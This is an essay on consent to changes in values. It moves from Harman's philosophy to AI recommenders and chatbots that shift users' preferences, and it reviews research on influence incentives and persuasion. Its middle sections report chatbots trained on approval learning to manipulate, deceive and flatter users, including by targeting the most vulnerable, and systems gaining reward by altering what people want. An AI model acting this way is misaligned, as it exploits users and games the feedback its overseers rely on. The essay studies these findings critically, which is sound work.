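Elizabeth Harman calls this kind of thinking "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning and thinks it is often sound. When she was deciding whether to spend an evening working on a philosophy paper or seeing a film, she concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. But in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) she also imagines a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, because her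 life will go much better if she becomes a mother later.

Harman holds that the girl's later gladness is reasonable and need not mean that love has clouded her judgement. A mother can admit that waiting would have been wiser and still reasonably prefer the life that includes her child. Before she conceives, however, she has no child to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable.

The case is a counterexample to a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later and will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what matters. It is the counterpart of van Fraassen's principle about beliefs. Harman argues that such a principle could hold for beliefs and still fail for desires, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, whereas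 what a person can reasonably prefer changes with her character and the people she loves.

A simpler explanation of what is wrong with the girl's reasoning is that she would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love the child she had later. Harman replies that if this were the whole problem, both choices would be reasonable, and having a baby at 14 isn't reasonable. Picking whichever choice would make her gladder wouldn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. Mary would be more intensely glad to have a fifth child than to have stopped at four, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about a prudent decision, but the fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. For the same reason, the lawyer can't settle her question by predicting that she would be more enthusiastic about life on the pill than without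 it.

Harman's case closest to the lawyer's is that of someone thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He likes his habit of challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy. He knows that the army would make him tougher and more obedient, and that he would come to value both changes. Harman thinks he can't infer from this that he should join. The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that her counterexamples all depend on love for a particular person, and the recruit need not come to love anyone. She replies that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe it in other cases. That seems hasty, since the principle might fail for mothers and still hold for recruits.

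She has a better answer in her list of facts that can defeat the reasoning. She says the prediction that one will be glad is normally some evidence that one is choosing well, though it never makes the choice right. It stops being good evidence if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last condition fits the recruit, and it fits even better the lawyer, who after a year on the pill may find it hard to imagine caring about the partnership as she once did.

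### Approval that the treatment causes

Someone's approval of a change is weaker evidence that it was good for her if she would have been likely to approve of a bad one too. Suppose a change in a person's values has an even chance of being good for her, and we ask her a year later whether she approves of it. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented, and those in the last two are calculated from them using Bayes' theorem.

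| What changed her | Approves if the change was good | Approves if it was bad | Chance it was good, if she approves | Chance it was good, if she regrets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of volunteering | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| A pill that encourages approval | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| A pill that guarantees approval | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

In the first row, for example, approval raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. In the second, her approval is almost no evidence that the change was good, but her regret would halve the chance that it was. So if the lawyer complains about the compassion pill while she is still taking it, her doctor should take the complaint very seriously.

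The problem of an intervention causing a person to approve of it is much greater for value-changing interventions than for a hip replacement. The recovered bipolar patient is somewhere in between. Treatment has affected her mind, but when she expresses gratitude for it, she has roughly the values she had before she fell ill, and many patients in her position are not grateful.

Later approval can't replace consent. Suppose the lawyer whose colleague drugged her coffee finds out after a year, says it was the best thing that ever happened to her, and asks for a prescription. She can forgive her colleague and agree to take the drug from now on, but she can't retroactively consent to the first year's doses. If later approval counted as consent, anyone could guarantee permission by using a drug strong enough to make the recipient approve of having been given it.

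Her approval would be better evidence that the change was good if it lasted after the drug wore off. If she stopped taking the pill, regained her ambition within the month and still said that the year had gone well, the pill could no longer be directly causing her approval, though she might have got used to her new life. Approval both on and off the pill would be stronger evidence still, as when a patient gives the same answer whether her brain stimulator is on or off. It would also help if she approved for reasons she had accepted beforehand. Before the first dose, she could write down what would count as failure, such as losing touch with her friends or letting her clients down, and check the list a year later. Her trainees could say whether she was kinder to them, which is a better test of compassion than her own satisfaction because the pill has not changed their values.

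### Withdrawing when one no longer wants to

Meier and D'Sa point out that consent normally implies being able to withdraw it. The lawyer is free to stop taking the pills, but that freedom is little use to her if they have taken away her wish to stop.

She might try to bind herself beforehand by signing a statement that her doctor must take her off the pill after six months, whatever she says then. Forcing anything on her would override a capable adult, which English law doesn't allow and which the nobleman's example gives us little reason to want. But the doctor wouldn't need force, because a patient generally can't compel a doctor to prescribe. He could agree from the start to prescribe the pill for six months, leave a month for the effect to wear off, and prescribe it again only if she still wanted it then.

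Under this arrangement, the treatment would continue only if the lawyer agreed to it both with her changed values and with her old ones. She could stop on any day during treatment, and at the end of each gap, with her old values back, she would decide whether to resume. The gaps would give her a real power to withdraw, because she needs her old values to miss her career.

It also lets people refuse further treatment on the basis of their old values, which may be bad ones. The slave trader who took a pill to make him abhor slavery would go back to buying slaves in the month off, and would refuse another dose. The compassionate lawyer might object to the month off itself. In the fifth month, she might dread coming out of it cold and ambitious, much as Gandhi would dread the murder pill. She could then find another doctor, and her first doctor couldn't prevent this. He would have to decide whether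 her dread was a symptom of the pill or a good reason to let her stay on it.

A friend could play part of the role of the nobleman's wife, but without her power to refuse. Before the first dose, the lawyer could give the friend a letter explaining why the partnership mattered to her, and ask the friend to read it to her every few months. The friend might also notice a change that the lawyer couldn't see in herself, as the Dutch patient's sister noticed an episode before the staff did. But the changed lawyer might find the letter rather sad, and she would still decide what to do about it.

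None of this works for a permanent change. Meier and D'Sa think patients should be told if long use of a stimulator might make its effects irreversible, because they could then no longer go back. If one dose of the compassion pill worked permanently, the lawyer could withdraw her consent only before she swallowed it.

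## AI systems that change the preferences they learn

A doctor who prescribes a pill to change a patient's values intends the change and can ask for her consent first. Some AI systems can change what people care about although nobody designed them to, so nobody thinks to ask for consent. These systems are value learners, which infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback and act on the estimate. The most familiar are recommender systems, which choose the next video or news story for each user.

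### How the incentive arises

Suppose a company wants its news app to show readers the stories they like, and measures liking by clicks. It trains the app by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually does more of whatever leads to a higher total score. The company expects the score to rise as the app gets better at finding stories that suit each reader, but the score also rises if readers change and click more on stories that are easy to supply. Training reinforces both. If showing certain stories in March changes what readers care about, and they click more in June as a result, training will make the app show more stories of that kind.

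The app then has an influence incentive, meaning it scores better under its objective by changing people's preferences than by satisfying the ones they already have. This can happen even if no programmer intends it and the program contains no concept of manipulation. It resembles the case of the woman in an oppressive society who could learn to like things as they were, except that she would at least be changing her own wishes rather than having an app change them.

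### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often describe the app's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The goal of training is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the user's preferences never change.

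Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a set of possible "cognitive states" for the person, each with its own reward function. The transition rule now covers how each action affects the person as well as the world. The same news story can therefore get different scores under the reward functions of two of her cognitive states.

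A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person evaluates events, so it covers beliefs and emotions as well as values. Carroll and colleagues group these together because methods that learn from people's behaviour cannot reliably separate them. A change of cognitive state may therefore be only a change of mood, like the one Ruth's brain stimulator caused.

The complication remains even if a single reward function includes the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, because somebody still has to decide how that function should score a story that her old self dislikes and her new self enjoys. Carroll and colleagues prove that once this is decided, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process, so the hard part is the moral decision rather than the mathematics.

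### Ten news stories

Suppose the app shows a reader ten stories, each either in-depth or sensational. At first she scores in-depth stories 2 and sensational ones 0. Seeing one sensational story permanently changes her scores to 0 for in-depth stories and 5 for sensational ones.

| Policy | By the values she holds at each step | By her initial values | By her final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in-depth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
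| Always sensational | 45 | 0 | 50 |

If the app always shows in-depth stories, it scores 20 in every column because her values never change. (It would score 0 by the values that sensational stories would have given her.) If the app always shows sensational stories, the first scores 0 by the values she holds when she sees it, and the other nine score 5 each, for a total of 45. The total for all ten would be 0 by her initial values and 50 by her final values.

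A recommender that adds up clicks uses the first column, because each click reflects the reader's preferences at that moment. Over *n* stories, always showing sensational ones scores 5(*n* − 1) and always showing in-depth ones scores 2*n*. In-depth wins by 2 to 0 if there is only one story, but sensational wins by 5 to 4 over two, and its lead grows with every further story. The app therefore has an influence incentive as soon as it is trained to maximize total clicks over two stories or more.

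Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the best long-run average score is higher after the switch than without it, influence always gives the system a higher total score over a long enough horizon (the number of steps over which it adds up its score). Here the averages are 5 and 2.

This suggests keeping the horizon short, and an app that considered only the next story would show this reader in-depth ones. But a short horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves readers disillusioned with the app, an effect that only a longer horizon captures. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A long horizon, though, gives a system time for slow kinds of influence that a short one rules out, so no horizon prevents every kind.

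### Eight notions of alignment

Alignment is the project of making AI systems act as people want, but it is unclear what that requires if a system can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Some depend on a baseline, meaning how the person's values would have developed if the system had done nothing. Suppose the reader's values would have stayed the same without the app.

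| Notion | Values used to score each story | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at that moment | Sensational |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Sensational |
| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | In-depth |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held without the app | In-depth |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at that moment, but the app may not alter how they develop | In-depth |
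| Myopic reward | Those she holds at that moment, looking one story ahead | In-depth |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| Pareto Unambiguous Desirability | Every set she could come to hold | Depends on what she would otherwise have read |

Real-time reward and final reward permit the most unwanted influence, and current practice resembles both. Final reward permits more, since it favours the sensational story by 5 to 2 even when there is only one. The app collects the reader's verdict only after the story has changed her, like a doctor who takes a patient's later approval as consent. Carroll and colleagues liken this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, a model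 can score well by flattering them or hiding information.

Initial reward protects this reader, but it would also hold people to values they have good reason to leave behind. If a therapy chatbot learned its objective from a man who endorsed his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it might go on encouraging them when he was about to question them. Initial reward also does not prevent an AI system from influencing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score it −10 at every step. By his initial values, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one.

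Natural shifts reward leads to the same bad advice about Derek if he would otherwise have gone on dreaming of poetry. It also doesn't reward any improvement in his values beyond what would have happened anyway. Constrained real-time reward would stop the assistant from turning Derek against poetry, but it also rules out welcome changes. For example, an AI tutor could not make its pupils fonder of French literature than they would otherwise have become. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, this constraint prevents the system from doing anything.

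Myopic reward allows clickbait and gives up the benefits of planning. Privileged reward is only as good as the values somebody chooses to privilege. One candidate, proposed by Yudkowsky, is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can observe that. Pettigrew's weighted sum is not among the eight. With two selves, it would fall between initial and final reward, and it would favour sensational stories if her initial values got less than 0.6 of the weight.

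Carroll and colleagues devised Pareto Unambiguous Desirability, or ParetoUD, to allow influence only when it is clearly welcome. A policy passes if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. From those that pass, the system must choose a policy that cannot be improved by one reward function without becoming worse by another. The idea has the same appeal as a treatment plan that Ruth would accept both with her stimulator on and with it off.

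In the news example, the result depends on what the reader would have done without the app. If she would have read ten in-depth stories, inaction scores 20 by her original values. Even one sensational story would bring the total below 20, so the app must show only in-depth news. But if she would have read nothing, inaction scores 0 by both sets of values. Showing her only sensational stories scores 0 by her original values and 50 by the altered ones, so it passes. The rule would let the app turn her into someone who no longer cares about serious news, because sensational stories are worthless but not harmful by her original values.

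Carroll and colleagues' main objection to the rule is the opposite, that it is too cautious. In their example, Bob does not want an app to show him conspiracy theories. He scores seeing them −100 and being left alone 10. If the app shows him the theories anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing them 100 and being left alone −100. Only inaction satisfies the rule, because anything else is worse by Bob's original values.

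Most of us would accept the app leaving Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but would want once she felt energetic. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Anyone who thinks the app should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana cannot get both answers from a formula based only on the scores.

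More information about Bob and Diana might distinguish their cases. Perhaps Diana, even when tired, wishes she wanted to exercise, while Bob has no wish to want conspiracy theories. The model cannot express such second-order desires directly, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding second-order desires to the model. A system could then at least take into account whether a person wanted to be changed, which none of the eight notions does directly.

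### Learning that cannot be rigged

Another way to deal with influence incentives is to restrict how a system learns what people want. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg proposed two conditions for a system that learns its reward function while acting on it.

A learning process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change the conclusion it should expect to reach. Suppose a news app assigns equal probability to a reader preferring politics and preferring sport. She will say politics if the app asks her on Monday, but sport if it asks on Saturday, when a match is about to start. The app can determine her answer by choosing the day, so the process is riggable. If sport is easier to supply, the app does better by waiting until Saturday, even if the delay is bad for her whichever she prefers. In an unriggable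 process, the expected probability that she prefers sport would stay at one half whatever the app did.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. It requires the system to be learning about a fact that its own actions do not alter. If an app tossed a coin and adopted the result as the reader's preference, each answer would still have an even chance, so the app would not be steering the outcome, but it would have learned nothing about her.

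These conditions work well when the fact to be learned is fixed. A person's present values are not fixed if the system can change them. An app that tracks a user's present values can guarantee that it will find a taste for sensational stories by showing her one. Its designers could meet both conditions by having it learn only what she valued on the day she signed up, because nothing it does later can change that. But they would then be using initial reward, which would hold her to those values however good her reasons for changing them.

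### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers began testing for influence incentives before Carroll and colleagues published their model. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues built toy environments in which a program could improve its results by changing the population it served. Programs meant to consider only immediate results sometimes did this when an outer training process selected among them for longer-run performance. In 2022, Carroll and other colleagues used simulated users to study recommenders trained for long-term engagement. They found that a recommender could avoid manipulative behaviour and still generate engagement if its training penalised shifts away from how users' preferences would have developed naturally.

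In late 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language-model chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the chatbots learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test on a few dozen users could easily miss the problem. Further safety training helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

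All these users were programs written to change or give in. The experiments show that training leads a system to influence users when it has a way to do so. They cannot show how much real people can be influenced, which requires experiments on people who talk to chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that the incentive also operates outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Flattery does not necessarily change a person's values, but the cause was much the same as in the simulations. The company used approval to measure quality, and the model could gain approval without giving better answers.

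### Telling a change of mind from noise

People also give different answers at different times when nobody is influencing them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens in moral decisions. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney and asked which patient should get the only kidney available. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. People could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions.

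On average, these 404 people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seem to have considered fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Others' answers varied more or less at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Simple AI models trained on the answers made 5% to 16% more errors in predicting the answers of the least stable participants than those of the stable ones, and the errors for the unstable group increased over time.

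Two weeks is too short to observe the kind of change the compassion pill would cause, and two-thirds of those who passed the checks dropped out too early to be counted. But the study shows how hard it would be to apply rules that compare a person with her own baseline. If a reader chose the in-depth story last week and chooses the sensational one today, the app may have changed her, she may have changed her mind, or she may just be tired. An assistant that treated every new answer as a new value would respond to random variation, while one that ignored new answers would hold her to opinions she had given up.

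### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant can change how someone's values develop even if it has no influence incentive. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model assistants that keep pulling people back towards the values they used to have. Their model represents a person's values as a point *V* in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's estimate of those values as another point, *M*. At each step the estimate moves part of the way towards the person:

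*M*(next) = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

The learning rate *λ* determines how quickly the assistant notices that she has changed. Meanwhile, the person moves too:

*V*(next) = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + social influence + random exploration

The term *α*(*M* − *V*) is the assistant's pull towards its estimate, which is always somewhat out of date. *α* measures the strength of this pull, though Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", assuming that people trust a well-aligned assistant more and so are more open to its influence. *E* stands for the values that would serve her best in present conditions, and *w* for how quickly she learns from experience what those are. The social term draws her towards the values of the people she knows.

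If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and we ignore the social and random terms, the person's values eventually trail *E* by a distance of (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*). Without an assistant the distance is *v*/*w*, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + *α*/*λ*. With the model's default settings, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, and the assistant doubles the distance. If *α* is raised to 0.5, the assistant multiplies the distance by 6. If *λ* is raised to 0.5 instead, it multiplies the distance by 1.2. Faster learning therefore reduces the harm, but any constant pull above zero still causes some.

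She may not notice, because the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate is *v*/*λ* however hard the assistant pulls. The assistant still seems to understand her, so she keeps using it, while her values and its estimate both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, they also found that stronger pulls slowed recovery after sudden changes in conditions.

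If the lawyer's AI assistant has ten years of her emails when she starts taking the compassion pill, it might keep filling her evenings with client dinners and drafting curt replies to trainees. It would then be acting somewhat like the friend with the letter, but every day and without anyone having asked it to.

To reduce the lag, Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull and speeding up its learning whenever a person's values are far from *E*. This works in their simulations, where the program is given *E*, but a real assistant would have to guess which values suit the times. The researchers concede that conditions may change for the worse, for example through the erosion of human rights protections, and that strong attachment to old values might then protect people. The model counts every move towards *E* as an improvement, so it cannot be used to determine when an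 assistant should weaken its pull.

### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and try to limit how much. They think ParetoUD would recommend doing nothing too often. They propose that a system try to improve a person's well-being within several constraints. For instance, it should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate.

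The constraint that bears most directly on influence incentives compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have under a baseline policy. It limits the distance between the two at each step and the sum of these distances over the whole period. In the news example, we could measure the reader's preferences as the points she gives a sensational story minus the points she gives an in-depth one. This difference is −2 at first and 5 after the change, a distance of 7. If the limit per step were 3, the app could not show her even one sensational story. If only the total were limited, the change would add 7 points to it for each of the remaining nine stories, or 63 in all.

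Kanwal and Tran describe the limit per step as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps how far the person may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she changes. This would protect Gandhi from the series of one-per-cent pills, as long as nobody reset the baseline after each one. It would also stop a good tutor from gradually giving a pupil a deep love of history. The limit on the total is strict too, because a small but lasting change counts against it again at every step.

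Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary with the setting, so that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. That seems sensible for tutors, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the baseline. A company could compare its news app with the apps its readers would otherwise use, which may already have made them fonder of sensational stories. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

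Another of their constraints requires that the person would not, at the end, wish that things had gone differently. Showing the reader ten sensational stories would easily meet this constraint, because by the end she scores them all at 5. Only the limit on influence rules it out, so it matters a great deal who sets that limit. She could set it herself when she installs the app, which would be the nearest thing to consent that these models allow. But if she can raise the limit whenever she likes, the small changes the app has already made to her preferences may make her more willing to accept further ones.

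## Conversations with AI that shift people's values

A limit on influence matters only if AI systems can change what people care about. The users that chatbots learned to manipulate in 2024 were other programs. In 2026, several teams had chatbots talk with real people and measured the effects.

### How far people moved

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight kinds of bad behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behaviour again. In four rounds they talked about something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats. In the other four they discussed the behaviour with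 the chatbot, which had been secretly instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5.

The chatbot succeeded in both raising and lowering ratings. Of the 47 people who rated the behaviour again two weeks later, 26 had experienced both kinds of persuasion. The ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings in the harmless rounds hardly changed on average.

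The published effect sizes are much too large. The abstract gives the largest as *d* = 2.069 and the main text as 2.269. With 26 people, either would give a *p*-value far below one in a million, but the published value is 0.008. The figures do fit the other results if they are the standard deviations of the changes, mislabeled as effect sizes. In that case, dividing each average change by its standard deviation gives the real effect size.

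| Direction | When | Average change | Published *d* | Recalculated *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Straight after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter | Two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient | Straight after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| More lenient | Two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

These effects are still respectable for a five-minute conversation, but they don't support the claim that the influence grew over the two weeks. High ratings in the harmless rounds had also drifted down by then, so the chatbot probably didn't cause all of the later leniency. Nobody discussed the behaviour in those rounds, so a balanced discussion might have had some of the same effect.

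It is also doubtful that the participants' values changed. Someone who now finds the teacher less shocking may have thought about the pressure he was under while still caring about children as much as before. The chatbot pushed towards the middle of the scale unless someone had chosen exactly 5, so it may have made people less sure of their verdicts without giving them new standards. The severity of the punishments they favoured changed little and inconsistently.

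The best evidence for longer-lasting effects comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points out of 100 more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

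The AI systems seem to have won by writing more, and faster, than the human debaters. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

In September 2026 the same team contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the effect of AI on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The follow-up suggests that most of the effect of one conversation wears off, though it was not an independent replication and the researchers had not preregistered it. Policy views are also more specific than values, and people may revise them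 after learning a few facts.

### A chatbot with instructions not to steer

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that, unlike those above, were not trying to persuade. In a preregistered experiment, 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas and wrote advice for the person facing them. One person, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to help them think, without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations instead.

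After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others, than the readers did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51), and all three chatbots produced it. It came mainly from a greater interest in success and status, while concern for others barely fell.

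The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which participants faced without AI. A change that fades within minutes is more like a mood than what is usually meant by a change of values, and Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values from the priorities active during one judgement. But a decision can outlast the state in which someone made it. If the lawyer discusses her partnership with a chatbot at ten o'clock and emails her firm at a quarter past, she will already have sent the email when her priorities return to normal at half past.

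Talking to the chatbots took about four minutes longer than reading, so the shift may have come from the extra thought rather than from anything in particular the chatbots wrote. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people discuss their own.

### Asking Claude who is right

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users who handed their moral judgements over to the AI. Sharma, the lead author, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations.

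This was moderate or severe in 7,883 conversations, or about 0.5% of the total. Severe cases, in which a user might write that she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance, made up between 0.01% and 0.076%. When distorted beliefs and delegated actions are also counted, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle raised at least a moderate concern, compared with under 1% of those about software. Typically, a user asked whether she was in the wrong, and Claude called her partner "toxic" or "manipulative" without asking what she wanted from a relationship.

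These rates measure opportunities for influence. In the main sample, the researchers found no conversation in which a user adopted a value judgement that was not her own, but they could have recognised one only if she had expressed regret before it ended. An AI company also has an interest in low figures, and outsiders cannot read the private conversations to check them. However, several findings are unflattering to Claude, and the team has published its classification instructions so others can try them on rival chatbots.

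### What users are told

A doctor offering the compassion pill would have to mention its effect on the lawyer's ambition. The researchers told their participants much less. Teng and colleagues had participants sign consent forms but concealed the chatbot's purpose. Rahman and colleagues said their study was about advice and AI, and revealed that it was about changes in values only at the end, when participants could still withdraw their data. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Psychologists often conceal such things because people behave differently when they know what an experiment is about. Ethics committees had approved all three studies, but people who agree to take part in a study of advice have not thereby consented to a change in their priorities.

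A company would have a different difficulty, because it may not know how its chatbot affects people. The three companies probably didn't plan the shift that Rahman and colleagues found. A company could now give users a short, accurate notice, for instance that talking through a dilemma may briefly make their own success seem more important. Sharma and colleagues suggest standard tests of the values that different models express, so that users can compare models before choosing one.

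Warning people about an AI's influence may not protect them from it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with a biased writing assistant in which warning people did not reduce its influence on their opinions. That is a reason to want other safeguards too, but a warning still lets people decide whether to accept the risk, just as a patient warned about a scar can decide against the operation.

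### Whether users could notice

People usually have to notice an influence before they can withdraw from it. Teng and colleagues conclude that their participants did not notice the persuasive chatbot's influence, because they rated it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The ratings cannot show this, since people can recognise a sales pitch and still like the salesman, and nobody asked the participants whether they thought the chatbot was trying to change their minds. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for the neutral chatbot, which talked only about cats. And a study of 53 people can easily miss a modest difference in ratings.

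The other experiments give better grounds for concern. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of their chatbot did not significantly predict how far their priorities moved, so a user could not safely judge the influence by how the conversation felt. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (*r* = 0.05). An AI conversation might contain 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour, with no chance to look them up, so this result doesn't mean that people were stupid or careless.

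The lawyer could still protect herself much as Ruth's surgeons might protect Ruth by switching off her brain stimulator. She could write down what she decided during the conversation, stay away from the chatbot for a day, and decide again. This should work if the shift fades quickly, but it would work much less well if she had talked to the chatbot every evening for two years, because a day might not bring back her earlier priorities. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future research.

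### Approval ratings

In a separate sample of over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions. The share was below average when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having actually made value judgements or taken actions that were not their own.

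Giving an AI's answer a thumbs-up is not consent to a change in one's values, just as being glad of the change afterwards is not. A man who asks whether he was right to walk out on his girlfriend, and is told that he was, may well give the answer a thumbs-up because he liked it, but that doesn't authorise anyone to alter his view of what people owe each other when they argue.

His rating is also weak evidence that the conversation was good for him, and training the company's next model on it could do harm by creating an incentive to influence users. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations to test one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. The model did not strongly favour answers that took over the user's judgement, but it did not reliably discourage them either, so the company's training neither simply copied its users' tastes nor corrected them.

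### What agreeing to use a product covers

Perhaps users consent earlier, when they open an account. They are normally adults with decision-making capacity, nobody has threatened them, and they can close the window at any time. They also ask for much of the influence. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations where people handed over moral judgements, nearly all of them actively sought the verdict, and the study rightly adds that deferring to someone is not wrong in itself. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she was unkind to her sister has surely agreed to hear that she was, and to feel worse about it.

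She has not agreed to everything that might follow. Asking for an opinion about her sister is not consent to gradually losing interest in her family. A sentence about "personalised experiences" on page nineteen of the terms and conditions would not establish consent either, since hardly anyone would read it and nobody could tell from it what was going to change. Similarly, the lawyer's doctor could not have given her the compassion pill just because she had signed a form agreeing to "wellness products".

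Her circumstances can also change. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A user in that state can still have the capacity to consent, but she may have accepted the terms months earlier, when she was calm and wanted help with a spreadsheet. That agreement is very little evidence of what she would accept just after her husband has left.

### Why conversation normally needs no consent

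If all this is a reason to require chatbots to get consent, it might seem to be a reason to require everyone to. Friends, teachers and novelists also change people's values, often on purpose, without asking permission. A listener can answer back or walk away, and she usually hears reasons that she can judge. People also couldn't consent in advance to many good conversations, because neither side knows where they will lead. A rule against influencing others without permission would forbid much of friendship and politics. The effects in these experiments are also mostly modest, and the human debaters changed people's views too, yet we don't expect people to get consent before arguing about taxes.

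Critics can reply that a chatbot has the same conversation with millions of people. If one friend makes the lawyer more ambitious, another may make her less so, whereas all three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people in the same direction. The researchers suspect the chatbots share an individualist outlook common in rich Western countries. Participants did not become detectably more alike, so even someone looking for uniformity could miss a common push of this kind. Still, scale alone cannot make consent necessary, since bestselling novels and national newspapers also reach millions without needing their readers' consent.

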